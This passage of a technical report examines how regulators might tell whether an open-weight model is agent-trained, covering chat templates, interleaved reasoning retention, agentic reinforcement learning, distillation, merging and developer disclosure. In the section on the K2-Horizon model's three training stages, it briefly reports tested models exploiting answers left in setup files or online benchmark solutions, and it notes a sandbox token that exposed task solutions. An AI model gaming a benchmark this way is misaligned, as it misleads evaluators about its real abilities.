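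The team chose Markdown definitions for everyday use partly because they took 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON, so the choice is little evidence of what the model can do in the other formats.

The shorter formats also caused an error that looked like a failure of the model. An early version left out some details of the tools, including the fields that an airline booking function required for each passenger, so the model sometimes supplied "date_of_birth" where the function expected "dob". Correcting the omission raised the average score on BFCL's single-turn tasks, across six combinations of formats, from 74.65% to 76.98%.

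This training did not make the model fully independent of format. After reinforcement learning, the team still found weaknesses with unfamiliar harness formats and used a final round of fine-tuning to address them. A convincing test of independence would measure the model on a format left out of training. Still, the K2-Horizon models learned several formats, so the weights can handle more than a template that prints only one of them would suggest.

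### What a template proves

If a developer's own template has a place for tools, the developer probably expected people to give the model tools. This inference is less reliable for base models, whose template may be a copy, and for derivatives, whose makers may have changed the weights but not the template. A missing template is much weaker evidence that the developer didn't expect tool use, since the format may be in a Python file and a harness can use plain text anyway.

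A template is poor evidence of competence. On Wang and Sang's programming problems, the number of parsed calls ranged from 1 to 88 with the same template. Executing calls doesn't guarantee success either. On 115 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, using the matching template and parser raised the number of calls Qwen2.5-Coder-7B executed from 0 to 636, but it completed only 10 tasks instead of 7, a difference that could be due to chance.

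A tool slot also doesn't show how long a model can keep working. The markup is the same for a single weather lookup and the three-hundredth command in a coding session. A shop's chatbot that checks one order needs the same slot as an agent that rewrites a program overnight. Even a perfect detector of tool templates would therefore only separate models meant to call functions from models meant only to talk, and it could misclassify most of the systems that a tool-only rule is supposed to permit.

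An inspector who can run the model can learn more with little extra work. Wang and Sang published a 98-line program that sends one request with a tool, checks the name and arguments of the resulting call, and then repeats the request with a setting that requires a call. A correct call on the first request shows that the weights, template and parser work together for at least one step. If that request fails, any of the three could be at fault.

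The formatting code sometimes contains a more specific sign of agent work than the tool slot. DeepSeek-V4's code, for example, normally removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns but keeps all of it when the conversation includes tools.

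## Reasoning interleaved with tool calls

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is ordinary generated text between tags, which let software hide it from the user. When a harness calls the model again, it can include the earlier reasoning in the prompt or leave it out.

*Interleaved reasoning* continues between tool calls and takes their results into account. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on open-weight models from the Chinese company MiniMax, writes an agent's run as

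τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, r_T, a_T, o_T),

where r_t is a stretch of reasoning, a_t is the action that follows it (usually a tool call) and o_t is the observation, meaning the tool's result. Each stretch of reasoning can draw on everything before it, including the earlier reasoning.

Two other patterns are easy to confuse with this one. In one, front-loaded reasoning, the model does all its reasoning before it acts or answers, so it cannot revise the plan when a result is unexpected. In the other, the model calls tools with no visible reasoning. The same weights may support several patterns. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models to work both with and without reasoning, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that one template setting switches between the two. To turn reasoning off, the template starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, and the model has learned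 to answer directly after it.

### Which reasoning stays in the prompt

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing date test. The run might have three steps:

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1: The cause is either the time zone or the leap-year rule. Check the time zone first. | Print the time-zone setting and list the files that call the date function | The setting is correct, and nine files call the function |
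| 2 | R2: So the leap-year rule is wrong. Nine files depend on this function, so change its body but keep its name. | Edit the function and rerun the test | The test passes |
| 3 | R3: The repair worked, and no other file needs to change. | Reply to the user | |

The user then asks the agent to tidy up the function. The requests, tool calls and results stay in the prompt throughout, but the reasoning that stays depends on the developer's *retention rule*:

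| Retention rule | In the prompt at step 2 | At step 3 | After the user's second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it every turn | None | None | None |
| Keep it until the next user message (DeepSeek-V3.2) | R1 | R1, R2 | None |
| Keep it across user messages when tools are in use (DeepSeek-V4) | R1 | R1, R2 | R1, R2, R3 |
| Require the caller to return it intact (Kimi K3) | R1 | R1, R2 | R1, R2, R3 |

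Dropping reasoning makes an agent rebuild its plan because each call gives the model only what is in the prompt. Under the first rule, the prompt at step 2 shows that the time zone was checked and the setting was correct, but not that there were only two suspects, so the model has to work out again what the check ruled out. DeepSeek-V3.2's rule keeps the reasoning during the repair but removes R2 when the second request arrives. The list of nine files is still in the prompt, but the model has to infer again that it should not rename the function.

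DeepSeek's earlier reasoning model, R1, discarded its reasoning when the next round of messages arrived. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that when the team copied this strategy for tool use, the model reasoned through the entire problem again for each tool call. V3.2 still lost its accumulated reasoning at each new user message, so *DeepSeek-V4* keeps reasoning across user messages, which its larger context window has room for. V4 still drops old reasoning in conversations without tools, where DeepSeek sees limited benefit in keeping it.

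Kimi K3's rule has no such exception. K3 always reasons, and Moonshot AI tells programmers to return each complete assistant message unchanged, both in tool use and in ordinary multi-turn conversations. Kimi's documentation calls this practice "Preserved Thinking" and describes it as always on in the coding model kimi-k2.7-code.

All these rules depend on the harness. Some harnesses, such as Terminus, put tool results in user messages. V3.2's template then treats every result as a new request and deletes the reasoning, so the second rule in the table has the same effect as the first. DeepSeek recommends running the model without reasoning in such harnesses. MiniMax (2025) found a similar problem soon after releasing its M2 model. The widely used OpenAI Chat Completions interface had no way to send reasoning back, so many applications dropped the reasoning.

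A server can refuse requests that omit the reasoning from earlier messages. In *Kimi 2.6 custom model*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes getting an error message after the first tool call saying that an earlier message was missing its reasoning. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own server can leave out this check.

### How much retained reasoning helps

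MiniMax published the best-known comparison in November 2025. It ran M2 on five benchmarks, first keeping the reasoning from earlier steps and then discarding it:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
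| GAIA | General questions that need tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Web research | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

All five scores were higher when the reasoning was kept, and the differences on τ²-Bench and BrowseComp were large. But MiniMax did not report the number of runs or margins of error. DeepSeek's comparison table also gives M2 a score of 76.9 on τ²-Bench, not 87, so the two companies evidently tested it differently. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* repeats the finding without figures and lists software engineering among the areas with particularly large gains, although SWE-bench Verified had the smallest gain of the five.

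MiniMax had fine-tuned M2 on trajectories in which reasoning alternates with actions and results, so removing the reasoning both took away information and gave the model a kind of prompt unlike those it was trained on. The drop in scores therefore shows how much M2 depends on its own format, rather than the value of interleaving in general. A model trained without retained reasoning might not need it as much.

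Tests on other models in 2026 partly support MiniMax. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, tested two small Qwen3 models on the multi-turn part of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. Keeping the reasoning raised scores by about 2–5%, averaged over three random seeds, which is modest because changing only the seed could move a score by about 3%. Scores fell more, by 6–8%, when the harness packed the whole history into one user message instead of using the model's own template. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason between tool calls, reports that preserving the reasoning helped on all seven of its benchmarks, including a 3.2% gain on a set of mathematics problems.

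In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. On 80 office, coding, security and web tasks, they deleted all the reasoning from completed steps but kept the actions and results. The average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8, and token use fell by 63%. Most of the improvement came from security and web tasks, while the coding score hardly changed. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens also raised the average by 5 points. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that agents generally need their old reasoning.

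Smaller controlled tests in the same paper suggest an explanation. In one, an agent scored 0.872 both with its full history and with only the latest reasoning kept. Deleting only the latest reasoning lowered the score to 0.760, and deleting all of the reasoning lowered it to 0.675. In another test, clearing the reasoning after the agent had saved the relevant code to disk made no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters most while a plan or conclusion is recorded nowhere else. Once the conclusion is in a file or a tool result, the agent can usually manage without the reasoning that led to it.

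M2 may have lost so little on SWE-bench Verified because much of an agent's progress there is saved in the code it edits. A web search may save less of that progress, because the pages an agent has read do not show which hypotheses it has already rejected. MiniMax did not test this explanation.

### Models that the marker misclassifies

Visible reasoning by itself is a poor marker of agent training. DeepSeek-R1 produced long reasoning traces for mathematics and code, but DeepSeek had not built it for tool use. A script that looked for reasoning tags would wrongly flag it as agent-trained.

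Checking for interleaved reasoning would lead to the opposite error with Kimi K2-Instruct and miss it, because Moonshot AI trained the model for agent work but not for long reasoning. MiniMax's model card for M2 lists the September 2025 version of K2 at 69.2 on SWE-bench Verified, almost level with M2's 69.4, but at only 14.1 on BrowseComp, against M2's 44. The lack of reasoning between searches may have contributed to that gap, but the models differ in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest SWE-bench Verified score in that table but scored only 19.6 on BrowseComp, so skill at web search seems to be partly separate from skill at agent work in general.

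DeepSeek-V3.2 allows a closer comparison because the same model can run with or without reasoning. It scored 73.1 on SWE-bench Verified in its main set-up and between 72 and 74 in several others, including one without reasoning. DeepSeek also experimented with reinforcement learning on artificial agent tasks with reasoning switched off, and the model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks. Agent training can therefore work without visible reasoning, at least for some tasks.

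Interleaved reasoning can also appear in models that weren't trained for it. In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), the method of calling tools in labelled plain text. A ReAct prompt contains a few worked examples that repeat a cycle of written thought, action and result. A model that is good at continuing text can follow this pattern on a new problem, even if it never saw a tool call in fine-tuning. Someone who saw only the output could mistake it for an agent-trained model.

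DeepSeek used much the same effect to start V3.2's training. The team had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but needed examples that combined them. It wrote a system prompt with instructions to call a Python tool up to 20 times during reasoning. The model followed these instructions unreliably, but it sometimes produced usable trajectories for reinforcement learning, which then made the behaviour more dependable. A single interleaved transcript is therefore weak evidence of agent training, and a high success rate over many tasks would be better evidence.

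### The retention rule as a sign of agent training

Checking whether a model's chat template retains earlier reasoning avoids some of these errors. R1 shows its reasoning but discards old reasoning, so a script that checked for retention would correctly not classify it as agent-trained. A ReAct prompt wouldn't affect the result, because it doesn't change the template.

A rule that depends on tools, like DeepSeek-V4's, should also produce few false positives. Retained reasoning takes up space in the context window and makes each call more expensive, so a developer who retains it only for tool use has probably prepared the model for tasks with several steps. Ordinary conversation seems to benefit less. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash, which can keep its reasoning in conversations without tools. Keeping it lowered the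 average result on three of four dialogue tasks and raised it on the fourth.

A template that retains reasoning only when tools are present is stronger evidence of training for tool use than one that can retain it in any conversation. This tool-dependent rule is probably the most specific sign of agent training in the template, but it doesn't show how long the model can work, and neither does a tool slot.

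The rule also misses many agents. K2-Instruct has no long reasoning to retain. LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, went through reinforcement learning in more than 10,000 environments across over 20 domains, according to *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). Yet its template drops old reasoning unless the programmer turns on a setting to save it, as hapticpaper's *LongCat Flash Thinking 2601* (2026) describes, so a script that checked only the default behaviour would miss this heavily agent-trained model. MiniMax wrote in its late 2025 comparison that most models other than Claude did not yet fully support interleaved reasoning, so the lack of a retention rule is weak evidence that an earlier model was not trained as an agent.

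Another objection is that anyone can add a retention rule by editing a file, which would make a chat model's template look like an agent's without changing the model's abilities. *Think or Remember* (2026) did something close to this in an experiment with gpt-oss, whose official template drops the reasoning from completed earlier turns. The experiment put each earlier stretch of reasoning back into the prompt without retraining the model.

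Comparing a copy with the developer's original file would expose other people's edits, but it would not help if the developer had a reason to leave the rule out. A company that wanted its agent classified as a chat model could publish a template that drops reasoning and explain in its documentation how to keep the reasoning. Customers who ignored the documentation might see only a small drop in performance on some tasks, as happened with M2 on SWE-bench Verified.

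Instead of checking the template, a regulator could run a model with and without its earlier reasoning, on the theory that agent-trained models would depend on it more. That would take far more work than reading a file, and the test would probably miss DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did better on Wang and colleagues' tasks after they deleted its reasoning.

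## Training on agent trajectories and in environments

Templates and retention rules are indirect signs of agent training, while developers' technical reports describe the training itself. Developers can use four methods. They can mix *trajectories*, the full records of agent runs, into mid-training, or fine-tune a model to imitate them. They can also use *agentic reinforcement learning*, in which the model acts in an environment over many steps and receives a reward for the outcome, or *on-policy distillation*, in which specialist models score the text that a new model writes. Developers usually combine several of these methods, so a definition of "agent-trained" that names only one can miss capable agents.

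### Imitating recorded runs

In mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the text of existing agent runs, which are scarce in ordinary text. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, a model that has seen few of them explores inefficiently once reinforcement learning begins. If it almost never writes a sensible series of tool calls, training has little to reward. Meituan therefore added synthetic trajectories to mid-training, where agent data made up only part of about 540 billion tokens.

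Some of these trajectories began as tutorials and other texts that describe a procedure. Meituan's software turned the steps into function calls and wrote a conversation between a user and an agent around them. Others began as working code. The team built small Python environments, recorded which tools needed another tool's output, picked a valid chain of calls, and then wrote a request that the chain would satisfy. They confirmed that the trajectory was correct by running the chain and checking the final state of the database. When allowed several attempts, the model solved more customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench with this data than with the older recipe.

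Models learn faulty behaviour from faulty trajectories. The mid-training sources for *K2-Horizon* contain 13.8 million examples with tools. Early versions included calls to tools that the prompt did not declare, and models trained on them often called tools that did not exist. One trajectory that passed every check at the time repeated the same empty action 819 times over 1,241 turns, with new reasoning on each turn. The team caught it by noticing that the terminal's output never changed.

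Moonshot AI produced its trajectories for supervised fine-tuning almost entirely by simulation. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and more than 20,000 synthetic ones. The team made thousands of agents by combining system prompts with different sets of tools, and gave each agent tasks with written criteria for success. One language model played the user, a simulator returned tool results and kept track of their effects, and another model judged each run against the criteria. The team trained only on successful runs. For coding tasks, where a simulator might get details wrong, real machines ran the code and its tests.

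This kind of imitation is close to reinforcement learning because it selects runs by outcome. But the selection happens before training and removes failed runs from the data. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own current attempts and is penalized for failures.

Developers also differ in how much of a run they train the model to imitate. Meituan kept failed calls in its tool-use trajectories but excluded them from the training loss, so the model could see mistakes without learning to repeat them. For most of the final fine-tuning of its largest model, the K2-Horizon team used trajectories whether or not they had reached a correct result, then repeated only the correct ones in the last 50 billion tokens.

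### One round of agentic reinforcement learning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system with published code called Agent World Model. It consists of 1,000 synthetic environments, such as shops and finance apps, each with a database and about 35 tools on average. One round of training has six steps:

1. **Task.** The system picks one of 10,000 requests. Suppose that a customer wants to cancel an unshipped order and buy the same item in blue.
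2. **Sandbox.** It starts an isolated copy of the shop with its own database, so that parallel runs cannot affect one another.
3. **Rollout.** The model reads the request, calls tools and reads the results until it finishes or reaches a limit. The record of this attempt is a *rollout*.
4. **Verifier.** A program compares the database before and after the run. A language model then reads that comparison along with the trajectory and returns one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error.
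5. **Reward.** A completed task earns 1, a partially completed one 0.1 and anything else 0. A malformed tool call ends the run early.
6. **Update.** The training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The language model's judgment is final in step 4 because database checks can be wrong. For example, a timeout in a synthetic shop might leave the database unchanged even though the agent acted correctly.

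The update needs a baseline, since a reward of 0.1 may be good for a hard task and poor for an easy one. K2-Horizon uses a variant of *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which runs the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If a group of G attempts earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that four attempts at the blue-item request receive rewards on Agent World Model's scale:

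| Attempt | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancelled the order and bought the blue item | 1 | +1.72 |
| 2 | Cancelled the order but bought nothing | 0.1 | −0.42 |
| 3 | Cancelled the wrong order | 0 | −0.65 |
| 4 | Wrote a malformed call, which ended the run | 0 | −0.65 |

The mean reward is 0.275 and the standard deviation is 0.421. Attempt 2 has a negative advantage because it scored below the mean. If the other three attempts had all scored 0, its advantage would have been +1.73, the same as a complete success would have received alongside three zeros.

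Leaving out a correction for rollouts that slightly older versions of the weights produced, the training then maximises

(1/G) Σ_i A_i × (1/|T_i|) Σ_{t in T_i} log P(o_{i,t} | q, o_{i,<t}).

Here q is the task, o_{i,t} is the token at position t of attempt i, and T_i is the set of positions whose tokens the model wrote. The logarithm is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, but each attempt now has a weight, which can be negative. Tool results affect the predictions but are not in T_i, so the model doesn't learn to write them. This exclusion matters because about 84% of the text in the K2-Horizon search specialist's trajectories was tool output.

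Every token of an attempt gets the same weight. If attempt 1 included a pointless search, the update makes that search more likely too, and only comparison over many groups can correct this. When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the K2-Horizon team discards the group. The model can therefore learn only from tasks on which its results vary, which is one reason to teach some agent behaviour by imitation first. The team also discards a group if any of its sandboxes crashed, since a reward of 0 would penalize the model for an infrastructure fault.

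Real groups are larger than four attempts; K2-Horizon's specialists made between 8 and 128 per task. One specialist was trained to produce office documents and other files. At the start of training, 32.2% of its trajectories contained a malformed call or a call to a nonexistent tool. By the end only 0.1% did, with almost all of the improvement in the first 30 updates. Its reward after penalties for bad calls rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, but its score for the work itself rose only from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the apparent progress came from avoiding penalties.

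Reinforcement learning raised the same specialist's success rate on a single attempt from 73.3% to 89.3%. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose less, from 90.7% to 98.1%. Reinforcement learning therefore extended the range of tasks somewhat, but mostly it made the model reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally after earlier training.

Verifiers can also reward the wrong thing. The K2-Horizon team put a GitHub access token in its sandboxes to raise GitHub's limit on requests. By mistake, the token also gave agents access to the team's private repositories, which contained the solutions to their tasks.

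### Thousands of environments

A model trained in a single environment would mostly learn that environment's quirks, so developers build many. Meituan automated this with software that takes a short description of a domain, generates a set of tools, a database and the code that connects them, and tests the result. Each domain has more than 60 tools, which are linked when one needs another's output. An environment starts with one workable chain of tools and grows by adding tools whose requirements the database already meets. Adding tools at random could leave the database inconsistent, so a correct solution might fail and be penalized in training.

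Up to 32,000 copies of the resulting environments ran at once on about 400 machines. Meituan also added faults of gradually increasing difficulty, because real tools are less dependable than simulated ones.

Kimi K2's reinforcement learning included software tasks that Moonshot AI built from GitHub issues and proposed code changes, with tests to check the result. The training infrastructure supported more than 10,000 sandboxes at a time. The abstract of Moonshot AI's July 2026 technical report, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence*, describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, with runs of up to a million tokens whose sandboxes persist between training rounds.

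*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer, cites the report's count of 51,219,741 sandboxes created from 1,505,678 disk images during K3's training and evaluation, or about 34 per image. Moonshot AI used virtual machines because agents had crashed the lighter containers that developers normally use. A sandbox can spend about 98% of its life waiting for the model to generate text, so the system pauses it during the wait and resumes it in about 49 milliseconds. The system can also copy a finished sandbox for the verifier so that scoring doesn't alter the original.

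Different groups of K3's training tasks used different harness configurations. The software could reproduce Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw as well as Moonshot AI's own harness, so K3 learned to work in several harnesses, including competitors' products.

Kimi K2's figure is the number of sandboxes that could run at once, while K3's is a running total that includes evaluation, so these figures cannot be used to rank the models. A published figure of this size is still strong evidence of agent training, because a developer has little reason to run thousands of sandboxes to train a model only for conversation.

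The reverse inference is weaker because environments have become cheap to make. Wang, Xu and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate theirs for about $57 per hundred. Running a large model in them many thousands of times costs far more, but a small developer no longer needs a team of engineers to write the environments by hand.

### Combining specialists

Many developers train several specialist models and then combine them. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Kuaishou used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate versions of the model in five areas: software engineering, web development, terminal work, web search and general tasks. It then used on-policy distillation to combine their skills in one model.

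Moonshot AI trained K3 in much the same way. According to codepointer, the company started with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to produce nine complete models, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort. It used these as teachers for a tenth model, the *student*, which it released.

The student attempts the tasks itself. For each token it writes, the training program looks up the probability that the matching teacher would have given that token in the same position. Before clipping, which limits extreme values, the reward for token y_t is

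log P_teacher(y_t | y_<t) − log P_student(y_t | y_<t),

where y_<t is everything before the token, including the task and the tool results. If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher would have given it 40%, the reward is log 4, or about +1.39. With the two probabilities reversed, it is −1.39.

The teacher scores every token the student produces, whereas GRPO gives one score for a whole run. If the student opens the wrong file, the teacher can still score its next command, whereas a student that imitates a collection of clean teacher trajectories may have no example of what to do next.

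DeepSeek trained V4 in a similar way. It first trained specialist models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combined their abilities in a single model by on-policy distillation.

Specialists can also be combined without distillation, by arithmetic on their weights. The K2-Horizon team merged five specialists this way for its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. The specialists covered search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and merging them took a few minutes. For most of the weights, the merge kept a change in full if only one specialist had made it and averaged the changes if several had. The merged model scored 19.5% on τ³-Banking, a test of customer service at a bank, compared with 24.0% for the tool-use specialist. On BrowseComp, the web-search test, it scored 68.1%, compared with 62.5% for the search specialist.

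### K2-Horizon at three points in its training

*K2-Horizon* gives scores for the 375-billion-parameter model at several stages, which few developers do. One test is Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal.

| Benchmark | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning and merging | After final fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
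| BrowseComp | 59.2% | 68.1% | 72.8% |
| τ³-Banking | 11.0% | 19.5% | 34.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, the final fine-tuning added 24.1 percentage points, almost three times as much as reinforcement learning and merging. This comparison has two large confounds, so it doesn't establish that imitation matters more than reinforcement learning for making an agent.

Reinforcement learning included no tasks related to Terminal-Bench, so the 8.3-point gain at that stage came from skills learned on other tasks. The final fine-tuning did include trajectories from Terminus-2, the harness used to run the benchmark. Terminus-2 requires each reply to contain commands in a particular JSON format and rejects replies it cannot parse. Rejections rose from 1.49 per attempt after mid-training to 3.26 after reinforcement learning, then fell to 0.11 in the released model.

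The fine-tuning also taught the model how to behave in this kind of terminal. When a slow command produces no new output, the agent should usually wait. It did so in 70.1% of such cases in the Terminus-2 trajectories used for fine-tuning, but in none of the 446 cases in the terminal data from the last stage of mid-training. Before the final fine-tuning, the model got stuck repeatedly interrupting commands in more than a tenth of its attempts, and afterwards in fewer than 1%. So part of the 24.1 points reflects familiarity with one harness, although the model also learned from new tasks and from the work of stronger models during fine-tuning.

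On BrowseComp, which had a dedicated specialist, reinforcement learning and merging added 8.9 points and fine-tuning added 4.7. How much each route helps relative to the other seems to depend on which one included training for the task. The three columns also come from a single training sequence, so they cannot show what fine-tuning would have achieved without the reinforcement learning before it.

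The final Terminal-Bench score is slightly too high. A language model acting as judge found that in 24 of 500 successful attempts, the model being tested had exploited something it should not have, such as an answer left in a setup file or the benchmark's own solution online. Counting those attempts as failures lowers the score to 66.9%.

Two smaller K2-Horizon models, with 32 and 36 billion parameters, come closer to isolating the effect of imitation because they skipped reinforcement learning. They scored 62.6% and 58.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, well above the much larger model after its reinforcement learning. This shows that a model can become a capable agent without any reinforcement learning of its own. It does not show that imitation is the better method, because the smaller models had the same advantage of practice with the harness.

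### What a definition based on training would cover

A rule that treated a model as an agent only if its developer had used agentic reinforcement learning would exempt both of those smaller K2-Horizon models. A rule that counted any reinforcement learning would still exempt them, because they had none, and would also include models trained with reinforcement learning only on single-turn mathematics.

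A drafter could answer that reinforcement learning was still involved indirectly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 generated most of the trajectories that the K2-Horizon models imitated, and the training of both included reinforcement learning. The rule could also count training on text from such models, but that text now circulates widely. The K2-Horizon team processed 30 public datasets with 16.6 million usable examples, which mix agent runs with ordinary chat, mathematics and safety training. Someone who fine-tuned a chatbot on a general mixture could come under the rule without ever running a tool.

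It would also be hard to trace where the text came from. Many of the models that generated K2-Horizon's data call themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning, and some leave fragments of their own tool-call markup. The team's software rejects examples with these traces so that the new model won't copy them, but this also removes clues that an outside inspector could have used.

A rule might instead depend only on whether the released model was itself rewarded for completing tasks. Read literally, it could miss DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two of the strongest open-weight agents. Their specialist models learned from task outcomes, while distillation rewarded the final model for writing what a specialist would have written. A regulator could reasonably object that the final model also acted in environments and received rewards, and that K3's distillation ran on the same infrastructure as its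 reinforcement learning. The rule would have to state whether this kind of distillation counts.

Merging is harder to fit into such a rule. The K2-Horizon team calculated its merged model's weights from those of five specialist models, so the merged model itself had not undergone any reinforcement learning at that point. To cover it, the rule would need to include models derived from agent-trained ones and set a threshold for how large a contribution counts.

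The obvious fix is to broaden the definition to include any model that was trained on agent trajectories in any way, or derived from models that were. This would cover imitation-only, distilled and merged models. It would even cover the mid-trained version of K2-Horizon's largest model, which is also available for download and solved more than a third of the Terminal-Bench tasks before any post-training.

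The broader definition covers nearly every recent general-purpose model. Trinity-Large-Preview would qualify because its training data included recorded coding runs, although Arcee AI presented it as a chat model. As agent data becomes a normal part of mid-training and public fine-tuning sets, the definition comes close to sorting models by release date. It would separate the chat models of 2023 from most models of 2026 without distinguishing the weak agents of 2026 from the strong ones.

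A minimum amount of agent training could narrow it. The unit would matter a great deal, because trajectories vary so much in length. When Wang, Xu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Agent World Model's tasks, the median run took six steps, while some of K3's training runs reached a million tokens. A threshold based on the number of trajectories would count a six-step purchase and a long programming session equally. One based on tokens would give more weight to long sessions, but also to tools that return a lot of text. Either would depend on figures that developers may not publish, and outsiders can add more agent training after release.

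## What developers disclose about agent training

A rule based on training would depend mostly on what developers choose to publish about it, which ranges from a nearly complete archive to almost nothing.

### Four grades of disclosure

The K2-Horizon release includes nearly everything a developer could disclose. For its six models, *K2-Horizon* lists 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of data. An outsider can load the weights from before and after a training stage and measure how the model's tool use changed. Someone with enough computing power could also resume pre-training from one checkpoint and compare the result with the next one.

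That second check is weaker for agent training because all 21.6 terabytes are pre-training data. For the later stages, the team released the software that produced the data. Rerunning it would produce similar trajectories but not the originals, because the models that generate them produce text partly at random.

Moonshot AI's technical report on *Kimi K2* is detailed but comes without the training data. The company released the weights from before and after post-training, so outsiders can measure the overall effect of post-training. Without a checkpoint between the imitation and reinforcement learning stages, they cannot separate the effects of the two. They also cannot verify the figure of more than 20,000 synthetic tools. They can try to reproduce the reported 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but many training histories could lead to that score.

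Arcee AI gave far less detail about Trinity-Large-Thinking. The model card mentions "agentic post-training", and in the announcement Atkins credits an improved "SFT and RL pipeline" (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) but does not describe the trajectories, environments or rewards. Outsiders can test the claim that the model uses tools better over many turns by comparing it with Trinity-Large-Preview. However, unlike Preview, the new model also reasons before it responds, so the comparison would not show how much of the improvement came from agent training.

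Few large developers disclose nothing about how they trained a model. Meta came close with Llama 4, for which it published no technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Meta did publish a model card, which lists estimated training emissions equivalent to 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide. Outsiders can test how well Llama 4 uses tools, but they have no detailed account of its training to compare with the results. Nondisclosure is probably more common for derivative models, because someone who merges two downloaded models may not know how their developers trained them.

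Fuller disclosure is also harder to fake. Arcee AI could have written "agentic post-training" about any model, but the K2-Horizon team would have had to fabricate logs and checkpoints that were consistent with each other. Omissions are harder to detect than false claims, because a technical report can leave out a batch of agent data without any visible gap, and even a full archive contains only the runs that the developer put in it.

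### What the transparency indices found

Two academic projects track disclosure across companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model. Several indicators concern post-training or the model's origins:

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
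| Capabilities it optimised for in post-training | 7 |
| Other models that the flagship derives from | 7 |
| All training stages and their objectives | About half |
| Code that lets others train and run the model | 1 (IBM) |
| Overlap between training data and benchmarks | 0 |

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The scores are not directly comparable because 55 indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. But they did find that fewer companies disclosed their training stages than in earlier editions.

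A company could get a perfect score without disclosing whether a model is agent-trained, because no indicator covers trajectories or environments. It could list tool use as a post-training target and reinforcement learning as a training stage without saying that it used reinforcement learning to teach tool use.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers few of the models most relevant to this report. It scored developers' flagship models as of May 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and left out Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, did not respond to the researchers, and NVIDIA declined to take part. Developers that release weights are not always open about training. The five open-weight developers outscored the closed ones on average, but DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, and these two each met only two of the twelve indicators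 on how a company acquires its training data.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products in 45 fields each. By design, it describes the products and not the models inside them, so no field records how a developer trained the underlying model. Nearly all the products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, which are closed. The index does show that a company can call a product an agent without documenting it well. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, and only 9 of the 30 products had published capability benchmarks.

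### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure, though mostly not to the public. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the regulator on request. This must cover the training process and methods, the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise, and the type and origin of the data. A developer that used agentic reinforcement learning could hardly cover those items honestly without mentioning it, but the Act has no separate item for tool use. Providers must also give some documentation to companies that build products on the model.

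The European Commission's July 2025 template for the public summary of training content covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning and alignment. In the section on synthetic data, the provider names any models on the market that generated the data. A completed summary could therefore show that a model learned from Claude's or Kimi K3's output, but the provider need not say whether that output consisted of conversations or agent runs.

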